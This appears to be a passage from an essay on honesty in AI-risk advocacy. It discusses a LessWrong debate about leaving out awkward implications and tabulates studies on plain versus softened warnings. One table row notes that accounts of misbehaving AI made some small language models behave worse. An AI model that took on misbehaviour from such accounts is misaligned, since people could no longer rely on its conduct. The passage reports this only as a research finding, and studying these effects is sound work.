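Some believers would publish the main argument but keep quiet about an awkward implication. In a 2019 LessWrong discussion, the example was that stopping global warming may do less good than people think if AI is likely to kill everyone. One view was that this is correct but better left unsaid, because people who care a lot about the climate would reject it and therefore reject the claim about AI, which was more important for them to get right.

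A critic called this marketing and said the same method would work as well for a company that wanted people to drink Coke and avoided saying anything that might offend Pepsi drinkers. He thought writers should try to inform readers, who may know things the writer doesn't, rather than control what they conclude. He also asked how people who think the public can't follow an argument explain their own ability to follow one.

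Another participant replied that some very influential people don't respond rationally to arguments. In this participant's view, leaving out a point that might make such a person dismiss a whole body of thought as disreputable is different from hiding good evidence against one's own side. Someone else was willing to stay quiet when listeners would probably misunderstand, but not when they would understand and then oppose the speaker's policy, because hiding a real drawback to avoid opposition seemed dishonest.

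The critic had asked sarcastically whether anyone planned to solve alignment by lobbying Congress. Someone later answered that, as of 2024, lobbying for a ban was part of the plan. That plan makes marketing more tempting, because a vote counts whether or not the voter understood the reasons for it.

One test is whether the speaker would be comfortable telling the listener afterwards why they left the point out. "We only had two minutes" and "I thought I would explain it badly" are good reasons, but "I thought you would stop agreeing with me" is not. By this test, a campaigner with a short slot on television needn't mention the climate, but should answer plainly if the presenter asks about it.

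### Which policy the findings favour

The studies and events in the earlier sections don't all point the same way.

| Finding | Policy it favours | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| On average, volunteers coped well with learning their risk of an incurable disease | Plain statement | They had counsellors and an answer that didn't change |
| Some anxious people reacted very badly to news about AI | Withholding, or gentle delivery, for people like them | A few individual accounts |
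| Fear appeals worked better when they offered effective action, and did not backfire without it | Plain content, with something to do | Most concerned dangers that people can reduce themselves |
| Newcomers at the Harvard lecture became more worried | Plain statement | They were few and had chosen to attend |
| Americans ranked warnings about jobs above warnings about extinction | Softer content | A ranking can't show whether a warning moves anyone |
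| Headlines about extinction did not displace concern about present harms | Plain statement | People saw only five headlines |
| Altman proposed OpenAI after reading about the danger | Withholding from people who might build AI | They have all heard the argument by now |
| A man who feared extinction allegedly attacked Altman's home | Gentle delivery, with peaceful things to do | One case, possibly involving psychosis |
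| Accounts of misbehaving AI made some small models behave worse | None, since companies choose what models read | Larger models showed little effect |

The findings support softening the delivery more than softening the content. Only the ranking of messages favours softer content, and following it doesn't require anyone to hide a belief. A campaigner who is worried about both jobs and extinction can honestly spend most of her time on jobs. If she cares only about extinction and talks about jobs because they poll better, she is doing what the critic on LessWrong objected to.

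None of these studies compared a plain warning with a softened one from the same speaker and then told the audience what the speaker really believed. A softened warning may work only until people learn what the speaker believes. Researchers could ask advisers who put the risk above 50% to brief congressional staff, choosing at random whether each briefing gives the adviser's own estimate or mentions only "novel risks". A month later, the researchers would tell all the staff what the adviser believes, then ask which laws they support and whether they would meet the adviser again.
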